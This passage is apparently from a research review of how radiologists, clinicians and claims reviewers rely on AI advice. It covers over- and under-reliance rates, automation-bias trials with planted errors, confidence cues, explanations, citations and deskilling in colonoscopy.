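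For airspace opacity, if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the best rule is to let the AI decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists take part in more cases, but only 51% even when a miss is very expensive. In most of those, they decide without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI decides the other 49% alone, mainly because when it was confident, it did better than radiologists who saw its prediction, even though seeing it helped them.

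If readers were ideal, many more cases would go to a person with the AI's prediction once a miss cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because the reader would always reach the same decision on them and there would be no reason to pay for her time. The argument for separating radiologists from the AI therefore depends on the mistakes radiologists make, and would weaken if they learned to avoid them.

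The rule that minimizes errors also saves $4.90 of a radiologist's time per case compared with having radiologists read everything unaided. A real hospital would probably save less, because the analysis handles one condition at a time, and a radiologist who still has to check the same X-ray for a broken rib saves little time by leaving the opacity to the AI. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew the AI had already taken the easy cases.

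Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's coauthors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists, according to RSNA (2025), which published their editorial. But withholding the AI's prediction may not always be necessary. In the online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show people its prediction on the rest. However, according to the abstract of the 2025 version, showing the prediction added negligible benefit.

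### Would the result hold today?

Greater accuracy doesn't remove the problem. CheXpert is an old classifier, and a better one might make confident predictions more often, which is when the advice helped. But in Bennouna's model, a more capable AI can make a person who neglects the overlap less accurate, because there is more shared evidence to count twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that this mistake does no harm when the AI and the person have entirely separate information. Newer systems may be moving away from that condition, since an AI that also reads the clinical history would have more of the same information as the radiologist.

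Language models give advice in words, which might help a doctor notice that the AI is relying on the same shadow as the doctor. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI. Bennouna analyzed ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with language models, and found that the AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points even though people gave its information only about a quarter of the weight they rationally should have. This shows that advice can help a lot even when people badly underweight it, though the questions were not medical cases.

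The reference standard is a more serious limitation. The AI beat 78% of radiologists when the team used the Mount Sinai panel's readings as the standard. When the team instead used the average of the other participants' readings, the AI beat only 43% or 48%, depending on whether those participants had seen the history. The claim that the AI beat most radiologists therefore depends on trusting the panel over the participants. That is reasonable given the panel's experience, but no biopsy or follow-up shows whether the panel was right. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients who already look ill.

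The average effect of the AI stays small under the alternative standards, ranging from a slight improvement to a 1.9-point increase in error. The harm from middling AI scores, which the theory has to explain, is more robust than the benefit of the history. That benefit is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only the cases on which the panel gave a definite answer, and it disappears when the standard comes from participants who saw only the X-ray.

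The participants had little time to get to know the tool. They saw its record on each condition and 50 example images with its predictions, but during the experiment nobody told them whether they or the AI had been right. In the design with four sessions, the AI's effect on accuracy didn't change significantly from one session to the next. Because participants got no feedback, we can infer little from this about what radiologists could learn on the job.

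*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. Reliance can change a great deal with experience, so the low weight that Agarwal and colleagues measured may not be permanent.

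It is harder to say whether the radiologists' judgment improved. They may have learned from later results that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't yet tell which. Patients' death rates stayed about the same, but they are an imprecise measure of whether radiologists read individual scans correctly. The tool also gave a yes-or-no alert instead of a probability, so the study can't show whether radiologists had learned to allow for the overlap or only agreed with the AI more often.

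## How well do professionals judge when to follow the AI?

Professionals follow AI advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong, but wrong advice still leads many of them to answers they would not have given alone. In two experiments with deliberately bad advice, clinicians scored 11 and 14 percentage points lower, though these drops were measured from different baselines. Clinical expertise partly protects against bad advice. Researchers know much less about what happens after months or years of working with an AI.

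### Counting who follows what

Every piece of AI advice ends up in one of four boxes:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person doesn't follow it | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The table yields two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

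Neither rate means much without the other. A doctor who accepts everything has an under-reliance rate of zero and an over-reliance rate of 100%, and a doctor who refuses everything has the reverse. Good judgment shows up as a gap between how often someone follows right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. (The balance between corrected and spoiled answers, described earlier, depends on the same two rates and on what the person answers instead.)

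How often a doctor agrees with the AI is a poor measure of how well she judges when to follow it, because agreement also depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose she follows 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she agrees with it in 84% of cases. If it is right 60% of the time, she agrees in 66%, though her judgment is equally good.

Reported trust is an even worse measure of how well professionals judge when to follow the AI, because it describes a general attitude and doesn't show which answers they would accept. Two doctors could both rate their trust in a system at four out of five while one accepted mostly right answers and the other accepted everything.

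### A study of trust in an AI agent

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, measured attitudes and something closer to behavior. They gave 315 examination-style cases with medical images to OpenAI's o3, which could search the literature, analyze images and run clinical calculators, and displayed those steps. They gave the same cases to o3 without its tools and to the older GPT-4o. Three American physicians judged the reasoning of the two o3 versions and ranked the final answers from all three systems by how willing they would be to adopt them.

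The study reports 23.9% over-reliance and 4.6% rejection of correct output for o3 with tools. These percentages have different denominators. The model was right in only 34.9% of cases, or 110 of 315, which gives the following counts:

| | o3 right | o3 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician ranked its answer first | 105 | 49 | 154 |
| Physician ranked it second or third | 5 | 156 | 161 |
| Total | 110 | 205 | 315 |

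Physicians over-relied on the AI for 49 of its 205 wrong answers and rejected 5 of its 110 right ones, or 4.5% (the study's 4.6% is probably a rounding slip). By these rates, they distinguished right answers from wrong ones well. But of the 154 answers they ranked first, the ones they most wanted to adopt, 49 (32%) were wrong. This can happen even with fairly careful users when the model is usually wrong.

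The physicians were much less discriminating in their trust of o3's reasoning. They approved of it in 265 cases, although o3 reached the right answer in only 110, so they approved of the reasoning behind at least 155 of its 205 wrong answers. Measuring only trust in the reasoning would have badly overestimated how many wrong answers the physicians wanted to adopt.

Even the ranking measures reliance imperfectly, because physicians had to put exactly one model first in each case. Their first choice counted as over-reliance even if all three models were wrong, and if two were right, the one they ranked lower counted as rejected. This makes the study's comparison between models hard to interpret. Physicians "rejected" 37 of 70 correct answers from o3 without tools, but o3 with tools had already taken first place in nearly every case it got right. The physicians also didn't commit to their own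 diagnosis before seeing the models' answers, so the study can't show how often the advice changed their minds.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that the field pays too much attention to trust, reliance and acceptance, and that evaluations based on these measures often miss when an AI is useful to clinicians and when it isn't. A doctor who reads an AI's list, confirms that she has overlooked nothing and keeps her own diagnosis may have benefited, but the four boxes would not record it. The two rates are still the best way to find out whether people can tell right advice from wrong, but that is a narrower question than whether the tool is worth having.

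### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers can measure over-reliance more directly by deciding in advance which advice will be wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomized trial of this kind with physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

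*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment run between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

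The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Only half the cases contained errors, so if the physicians did equally well on the other half, their scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted GPT-4o, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

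The 14-point difference combines any harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of unaltered advice, so it does not measure how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. Both groups received AI advice, according to the trial's registration, also titled *Trust or Verify?*. On the three altered cases, one group received unaltered advice and the other received bad advice. A third group without AI would have separated the harm from the lost benefit.

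Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that any wrong information has this effect. A physician who reads a mistaken referral letter, or hears a confident misdiagnosis from a senior colleague, may also reach the wrong answer. On this reading, the trial shows that people use the information they receive, and the effect has little to do with automation.

To decide between the two readings, researchers could give two groups of physicians the same advice, telling one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a colleague. Within each group, some physicians would get correct advice and others wrong advice. Suppose wrong advice lowers scores by 14 points when physicians are told it came from an AI. If it also lowers them by 14 points when physicians are told it came from a colleague, the critics are right. If it lowers them by only 6 points in the colleague group,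 the other 8 points come from believing that a machine wrote the advice.

This design would not test whether physicians accept a language model's errors because the writing is fluent and persuasive, regardless of who they think wrote it. Testing that would require varying the writing as well as the label.

Under either interpretation, the trial shows over-reliance, but the reason people follow wrong advice affects which remedy to choose. If physicians defer too much to machines in particular, warnings about AI might help. If they are equally vulnerable to wrong information from any source, it would help more to reduce the number of errors that reach them or to make claims easier to check. The next section covers one remedy that Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

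### Explanations did not rescue bad advice

An earlier experiment did compare bad advice with no advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published it in *JAMA* in 2023, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the results. The 572 participants were clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. They used a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing the patient's breathing failure. The team made some of the AI models systematically biased, and some predictions came with an image-based explanation.

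| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanation | 63.9% |

With the biased models, explanations recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Regulators had hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice a model's mistakes.

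Biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as standard advice raised it. If clinicians responded the same way to a mixture of the two, AI without explanations would lower their accuracy overall once more than about one case in five came with biased advice.

People can in principle learn to spot systematic errors, but these clinicians saw only a few cases, and two-thirds of them hadn't known that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. The experiment shows how clinicians respond to an unfamiliar tool, but it is weaker evidence about clinicians who have used the same tool for a year and know its usual errors.

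Explanations have changed considerably since then. An image model can mark the part of an X-ray that influenced its prediction, whereas a language model can write an argument for its diagnosis. Written arguments are easier to check against the facts of the case, but they can be persuasive even when they are wrong. Yan and colleagues found that physicians' most common reason for approving of o3's reasoning was that it cited guidelines and literature, yet the physicians still ranked 49 wrong answers first.

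### What expertise changes

A Korean study published in *Radiology* in August 2026 tested a language model's written rationales on readers with different levels of expertise. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases using X-ray, CT, MRI or PET images, along with the model's suggested diagnosis and rationale. Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital rated the quality of each rationale.

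Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). The latter would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion to 63%. In one case, the model mistook a benign-sounding chest wall mass, a solitary fibrous tumor, for synovial sarcoma. It gave a persuasive rationale, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers began with a wrong diagnosis, but a strong rationale for the correct one, the fungal infection mucormycosis, led all five to the right answer.

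Good writing therefore makes readers rely on the AI more in general, without helping them tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. Expertise did help, reducing the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54) enough to cut a 50% chance to 35%. Readers' confidence also reduced those odds, but by less (odds ratio 0.80).

These are associations among only ten readers. We also can't tell from the study how much a better model matters. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases and GPT-4o in 27%, but GPT-4o had to interpret the images itself, while GPT-5 received descriptions written by radiologists, who had already done much of the difficult work.

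Expertise can also make people reject good advice. Song and colleagues warn that expertise may anchor a reader to a first impression, and the radiologists in the knee MRI study described earlier mostly stuck to their first answers.

A trial of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, also found that AI helped less experienced doctors more. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors using software that marks possible polyps on the screen. Among doctors who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. For those who had done more than 1,000, the share did not change significantly, going from 28.3% to 26.7%.

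The experienced doctors may have had little to gain from the tool, or they may have ignored it because they disliked it. Some participants found its sound alerts disturbing. The experienced doctors' detection rate was lower than the novices' throughout, which suggests they had room to improve, but the two groups saw different patients and novices may overestimate the size of polyps.

### When errors are rare

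The experiments above exposed people to far more errors than they would see with a good system. GPT-4o gave one group in Pakistan wrong recommendations in half the cases, and o3 was wrong in about two-thirds of Yan and colleagues' cases. A hospital probably wouldn't keep a tool that was wrong so often. The doctor's task is different with an AI that is wrong once in 100 cases, because almost every check confirms that the AI was right.

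Suppose checking an answer properly takes two minutes and always reveals any error. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, a doctor spends 20 minutes on average for each error she finds, and if it errs in 1%, she spends 200. A busy doctor therefore has an understandable reason to check less as the AI improves, and she will then catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

Checking less also leaves her with a poorer idea of how reliable the AI is. Even if she finds no AI errors in 100 careful checks, that is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. If the errors are concentrated in an uncommon group of patients, she may use the system for years before seeing enough errors to recognize the pattern.

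AHRQ, the US government's health-care research agency, cautions in a brief on AI and diagnostic safety that keeping a human in the loop assumes people will review effectively and consistently, and that they don't always do so. Reviewing habits can also change quickly, as they did among the American radiologists who came to reject far fewer of the blood clots an AI flagged.

Rare errors are also hard to study. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, 1,000 cases contain about ten wrong answers. If the doctor follows three of them, the measured over-reliance rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. Planting more errors narrows that range but makes the experiment less realistic. Participants may become suspicious after the second or third obvious mistake, and the experiment would then underestimate over-reliance in ordinary work.

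Time pressure probably makes these problems worse. In an editorial accompanying Jabbour and colleagues' study, Rohan Khera and coauthors argued that the usual pressures on clinicians would compound errors from automation bias. The trial in Pakistan can't test this because every physician had the same 75 minutes, about 12 minutes a case. A direct test would plant the same errors in the AI advice every physician sees, randomly vary the time allowed, and compare over-reliance rates. It should also measure under-reliance, since hurried doctors might ignore advice that takes too long to read.

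### Does unaided skill decline?

Doctors who have used an AI to help with visual examinations may perform worse when it is switched off, an effect researchers usually call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in that study.

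Four Polish centers introduced polyp-detecting AI at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial. The system turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared non-AI colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with non-AI colonoscopies from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

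Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found them in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days when they worked without it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers such differences between patients a major concern and notes that the study doesn't make clear whether all the later patients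 were randomly assigned to examination without AI. The study also has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

The results on days with AI add to the uncertainty. The detection rate on those days was 25.3%, below the 28.4% recorded before the AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients could explain a fall on both kinds of day, as could a general decline in the doctors' attention that the AI only partly made up for.

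Doctors may have become less attentive without losing skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They used this argument to dismiss natural drift over time, but it also makes a loss of skill less likely than a change in habits. Two experiments they cite also suggest a change in habits. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when using AI. In the other, readers of mammograms detected significantly less when they expected AI support.

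Even so, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because exposure to it had already weakened the doctors' unaided work. In their own study, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% within the later period, but detection with AI was no higher than in the period before. Zhou replies that the suggestion about trials is hard to support without knowing, for each one, whether the doctors in the comparison group had already used AI.

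Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues measured each Norwegian doctor's polyp detection before, during and after AI use, across 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows their results beside the Polish ones, but the rows are not directly comparable because the Norwegian team counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas.

| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, afterwards |
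|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the estimate makes a decline as large as the Polish one unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a fall of up to about five points. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost vanished once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. This group also gained ordinary experience over about two years of follow-up, which could hide some deskilling.

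Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI enough to lose any skill, since it hadn't changed their detection rate.

A Japanese study weakens the idea that doctors' unaided work suffers whenever they alternate between working with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one center where half the rooms had AI and doctors worked in both kinds of room. Over three years, adenoma detection without AI did not decline. But, like the Norwegian trial, the study ran long enough that ordinary learning could have masked a loss.

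In a letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), two researchers point out that doctors in the rooms without AI found larger adenomas more often and invasive cancers more than twice as often. They propose that the software draws doctors' attention to tiny, mostly harmless growths and away from dangerous ones. The study matched patients statistically instead of randomizing them, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. But if the researchers' explanation is right, doctors could harm patients even by accepting the AI's correct marks, and counting how often they followed or rejected its advice would not reveal that harm.

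### Claims reviewers

All of these studies tested clinicians looking for disease, and their results may not apply to insurance claims reviewers. Reviewers compare a request with written criteria, which could make an AI's mistakes easier to spot than mistakes about a faint shadow on a scan. But few patients appeal, so a reviewer who wrongly follows an AI's recommendation to deny a claim will usually never find out.

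To measure how much reviewers rely on the AI, researchers could have them decide requests before and after seeing its recommendation, as in the studies of diagnosis, with independent clinicians supplying the reference standard. An insurer's records of how often reviewers agree with the AI can't replace this. If an AI recommends 100 denials and two are wrong, a reviewer who reads every file carefully and catches both errors agrees with it 98% of the time, while one who signs everything agrees 100% of the time. Their agreement rates are almost identical, but the first reviewer has an over-reliance rate of zero and the second a rate of 100%.

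Reviewers also may not be free to disagree with the AI, as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege. If an employer punishes staff for departing from the AI's recommendations, a high rate of following them reflects the job's requirements and shows little about whether reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

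## What helps professionals learn when to trust the AI?

Professionals learn when to trust an AI mainly by finding out, case after case, whether they or the AI were right. Because they seldom find out in radiology and claims review, researchers have tried substitutes such as confidence signals, explanations and links to sources. In one randomized trial, a color-coded confidence signal combined with a reminder of the AI's usual accuracy raised doctors' scores. Explanations and links to sources often make doctors accept more of the AI's advice, including wrong advice.

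A remedy improves trust calibration only if it widens the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose a doctor accepts 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, and a warning label lowers those figures to 80% and 30%. The gap is still 50 points, so the label has made her more suspicious but no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, she now rejects nine more right answers and only one more wrong answer.

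### What learning requires

Without feedback, a doctor can't tell whether following the AI was a mistake. A radiologist usually sends off her report, and the biopsy result goes weeks later to the doctor who ordered it. The feedback she does get is more likely to reveal the AI's false alarms than the cancers it missed. If she follows the AI in flagging a harmless nodule, a biopsy may expose the error, but nobody orders a biopsy when she follows it in wrongly clearing a patient, and the cancer may turn up a year later at another hospital.

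Claims reviewers, like diagnosticians, seldom learn of their mistakes, because patients appeal so few claims decisions. In both jobs, a wrong decision can seem correct when nobody reports a problem. Independent re-reviews of a random sample of cases can provide the missing feedback.

Professionals also need to see enough cases to learn when to trust the AI. Suppose an AI misreads 30% of scans from patients with scarred lungs, who make up 5% of the caseload. A radiologist would have to read about 670 scans to see ten of those errors.

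Finally, the AI's errors must follow a pattern that she can see before she knows the outcome. Scarring is visible on the scan, so she can learn to be wary of the AI when she sees it. If the errors depend on a scanner setting that she never sees, she will learn from feedback only that the AI is sometimes wrong.

Professionals learn less from experience when they get no feedback. The reanalysis of older experiments described earlier found better results when participants learned the right answer after each case.

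### A traffic light for advice

The most direct test of a remedy is a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians trained to use language models each evaluated six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and the researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six.

One group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to Qazi and colleagues' trial registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the color. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise.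 For example, if the usual accuracy were 85% and the ratings were 95%, 90% and 55%, the average would be 80% and the light would be red.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is useful, but the interval includes both very small and very large effects.

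An overall score can't show whether the cues pass the test above. The 7.6-point gain could reflect an improvement of about 15 points on the three flawed cases and no change on the others, or an improvement of 20 on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones, if the cues made physicians doubt good advice. In a clinic where only 5% of the advice is wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 0.8 points and the second would lower it by nearly 4.

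The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the three models to catch. Zöller and colleagues found that when a language model makes its own mistakes, other models often make the same ones, so the light could be green for a wrong answer. If the other models do catch an error, the system could correct the recommendation before any doctor reads it, which might be better than showing it with a red light.

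The trial tested both cues together, so either could have caused the gain. The accuracy reminder also relies on a test score, which may not reflect how well the AI does the work at hand. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that many benchmarks focus on final answers or exam-style questions, while real care involves uncertainty and stepwise decisions.

### When a confidence score helps

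A confidence score can help a doctor decide case by case whether to trust the AI, if the model is well calibrated. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. Her AI shows 95% confidence on half the cases and 60% on the other half, and both figures are accurate. If she follows the AI on the first half and her own judgment on the second, she will be right 87.5% of the time, which is better than either alone. But if the AI is really right on only 70% of the cases it marks 95%, she will be right 75% of the time with the same approach, and would do better to ignore the AI.

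An AI's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help professionals judge when to trust it. An AI that reports 90% confidence on every case and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. A model can also be well calibrated for patients overall but overconfident for one group. These problems may partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from showing users the AI's confidence.

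A display could also guard against the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found. The radiologist would enter her own estimate first, and the screen would then show how often past patients with that combination of radiologist and AI estimates had the disease. In the earlier example, where she says 60% and the AI says 30%, the screen would show 43%. The hospital would need many past cases with a radiologist's estimate, an AI score and a trustworthy outcome, which few hospitals are likely to have.

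Without such help, doctors must rely on a general impression of how good the AI is. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians judge case analyses written by language models and by doctors. The physicians saw models with higher benchmark scores as more capable, but the differences they perceived shrank toward the top of the range. A doctor may therefore hardly notice when a strong model replaces a weaker one.

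### Explanations and citations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for a language model to explain its diagnoses. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or as a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

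| Format | GPT-4 right (first choice) | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.)

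The list of five diagnoses did worst by this test. Radiologists usually followed its first diagnosis, even when that diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering other diagnoses.

Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. The table supports this only weakly, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it included step-by-step reasoning as when it gave only the diagnosis. Part of the gain must come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in all three formats. However, that check excludes many informative cases, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness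 still found an advantage.

The wrong-advice figures also depend on very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on five of the 20 cases in the first format, seven in the second and four in the third, so the errors in the list format may simply have been more convincing.

Citations have a similar weakness. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to them. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered questions alone, read CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

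| Starting position | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 93 of 121 switched to CORA's answer (77%) | 17 of 50 switched (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 15 of 23 gave up their answer (65%) | 2 of 25 gave it up (8%) |

When a source appeared to support CORA's advice, physicians accepted both right and wrong advice more often, and the gap between the two acceptance rates fell from 26 points to 12. Their response was reasonable, because CORA's answer was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question thought a source supported it, compared with 66% otherwise. A supporting source is therefore generally a good sign, but it gives little protection against a wrong answer that comes with a plausible source.

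Only 23 cases fell in the worrying cell, so the true share who gave up a right answer could be anywhere from 47% to 83%. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a physician who already liked CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much the citations added.

Beginners may be misled by wrong AI explanations yet gain little from correct ones. In a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

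### More trust is not better calibration

Atomic fact-checking goes further than ordinary citations by breaking a treatment recommendation into separate claims and linking each one to the guideline that supports it. In a 2026 randomized trial in oncology, Adams, Marx and colleagues collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians. The share expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%, a far larger effect than that of more traditional ways of explaining the AI's answer.

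The rise in trust to 66.5% is a large change in attitude, but it doesn't show better calibration. Trust could have risen just as much for wrong recommendations as for right ones, leaving clinicians no better at telling them apart. Researchers could test this by planting errors in some recommendations and comparing how often clinicians accept the correct and incorrect ones.

There is reason to hope the method would pass, because a clinician can check a single claim about a dose more easily than a whole treatment plan. But a plan can be wrong even if every claim in it is true. For example, the AI may correctly say that a guideline recommends a drug but leave out that the patient's kidneys are failing. Checking also takes skill and time. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues stress how hard it is to appraise the large and varied medical literature.

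Information about a model's validation can increase physicians' trust in it even when they absorb little of that information. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, gave physicians a model's predictions for invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, along with information about how well the model had performed in validation. The physicians rated the model as more reliable after viewing that information, but most couldn't describe the validation they had just read about.

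Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found three recurring factors: the clinician's experience, explanations, and the clinician's existing attitudes toward AI. Experienced clinicians may gain less from AI, though the studies disagree. Explanations can increase trust, including trust in wrong recommendations, and existing attitudes affect whether clinicians accept advice. Jackson and colleagues want future studies to aim for appropriate trust instead of more trust.

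### Answering first, and stopping to judge

A doctor who answers before seeing the AI's advice is less likely to copy a wrong answer, but she may cling to her own, as the radiologists in the knee MRI study did. Answering first can therefore make her less likely to accept right advice as well as wrong advice. A more dependable benefit is the record of what she would have done alone, which she needs in order to learn from the outcome.

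Asking doctors to judge the AI's advice did not improve their diagnostic accuracy in a small Japanese study from 2023. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians written histories of 20 patients, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half the physicians also had to say whether the correct diagnosis was on the list. That half diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

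The physicians were right 61.5% of the time about whether the AI's list included the correct diagnosis. Half the lists did, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Being asked made them think about whether to trust the AI, but it gave them no new information to decide with. Ten physicians per group is also too few to rule out a modest benefit.

### Training on the AI's mistakes

General courses on AI don't fully protect professionals from being misled by flawed advice. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had all taken one and still did worse when the AI's advice was flawed.

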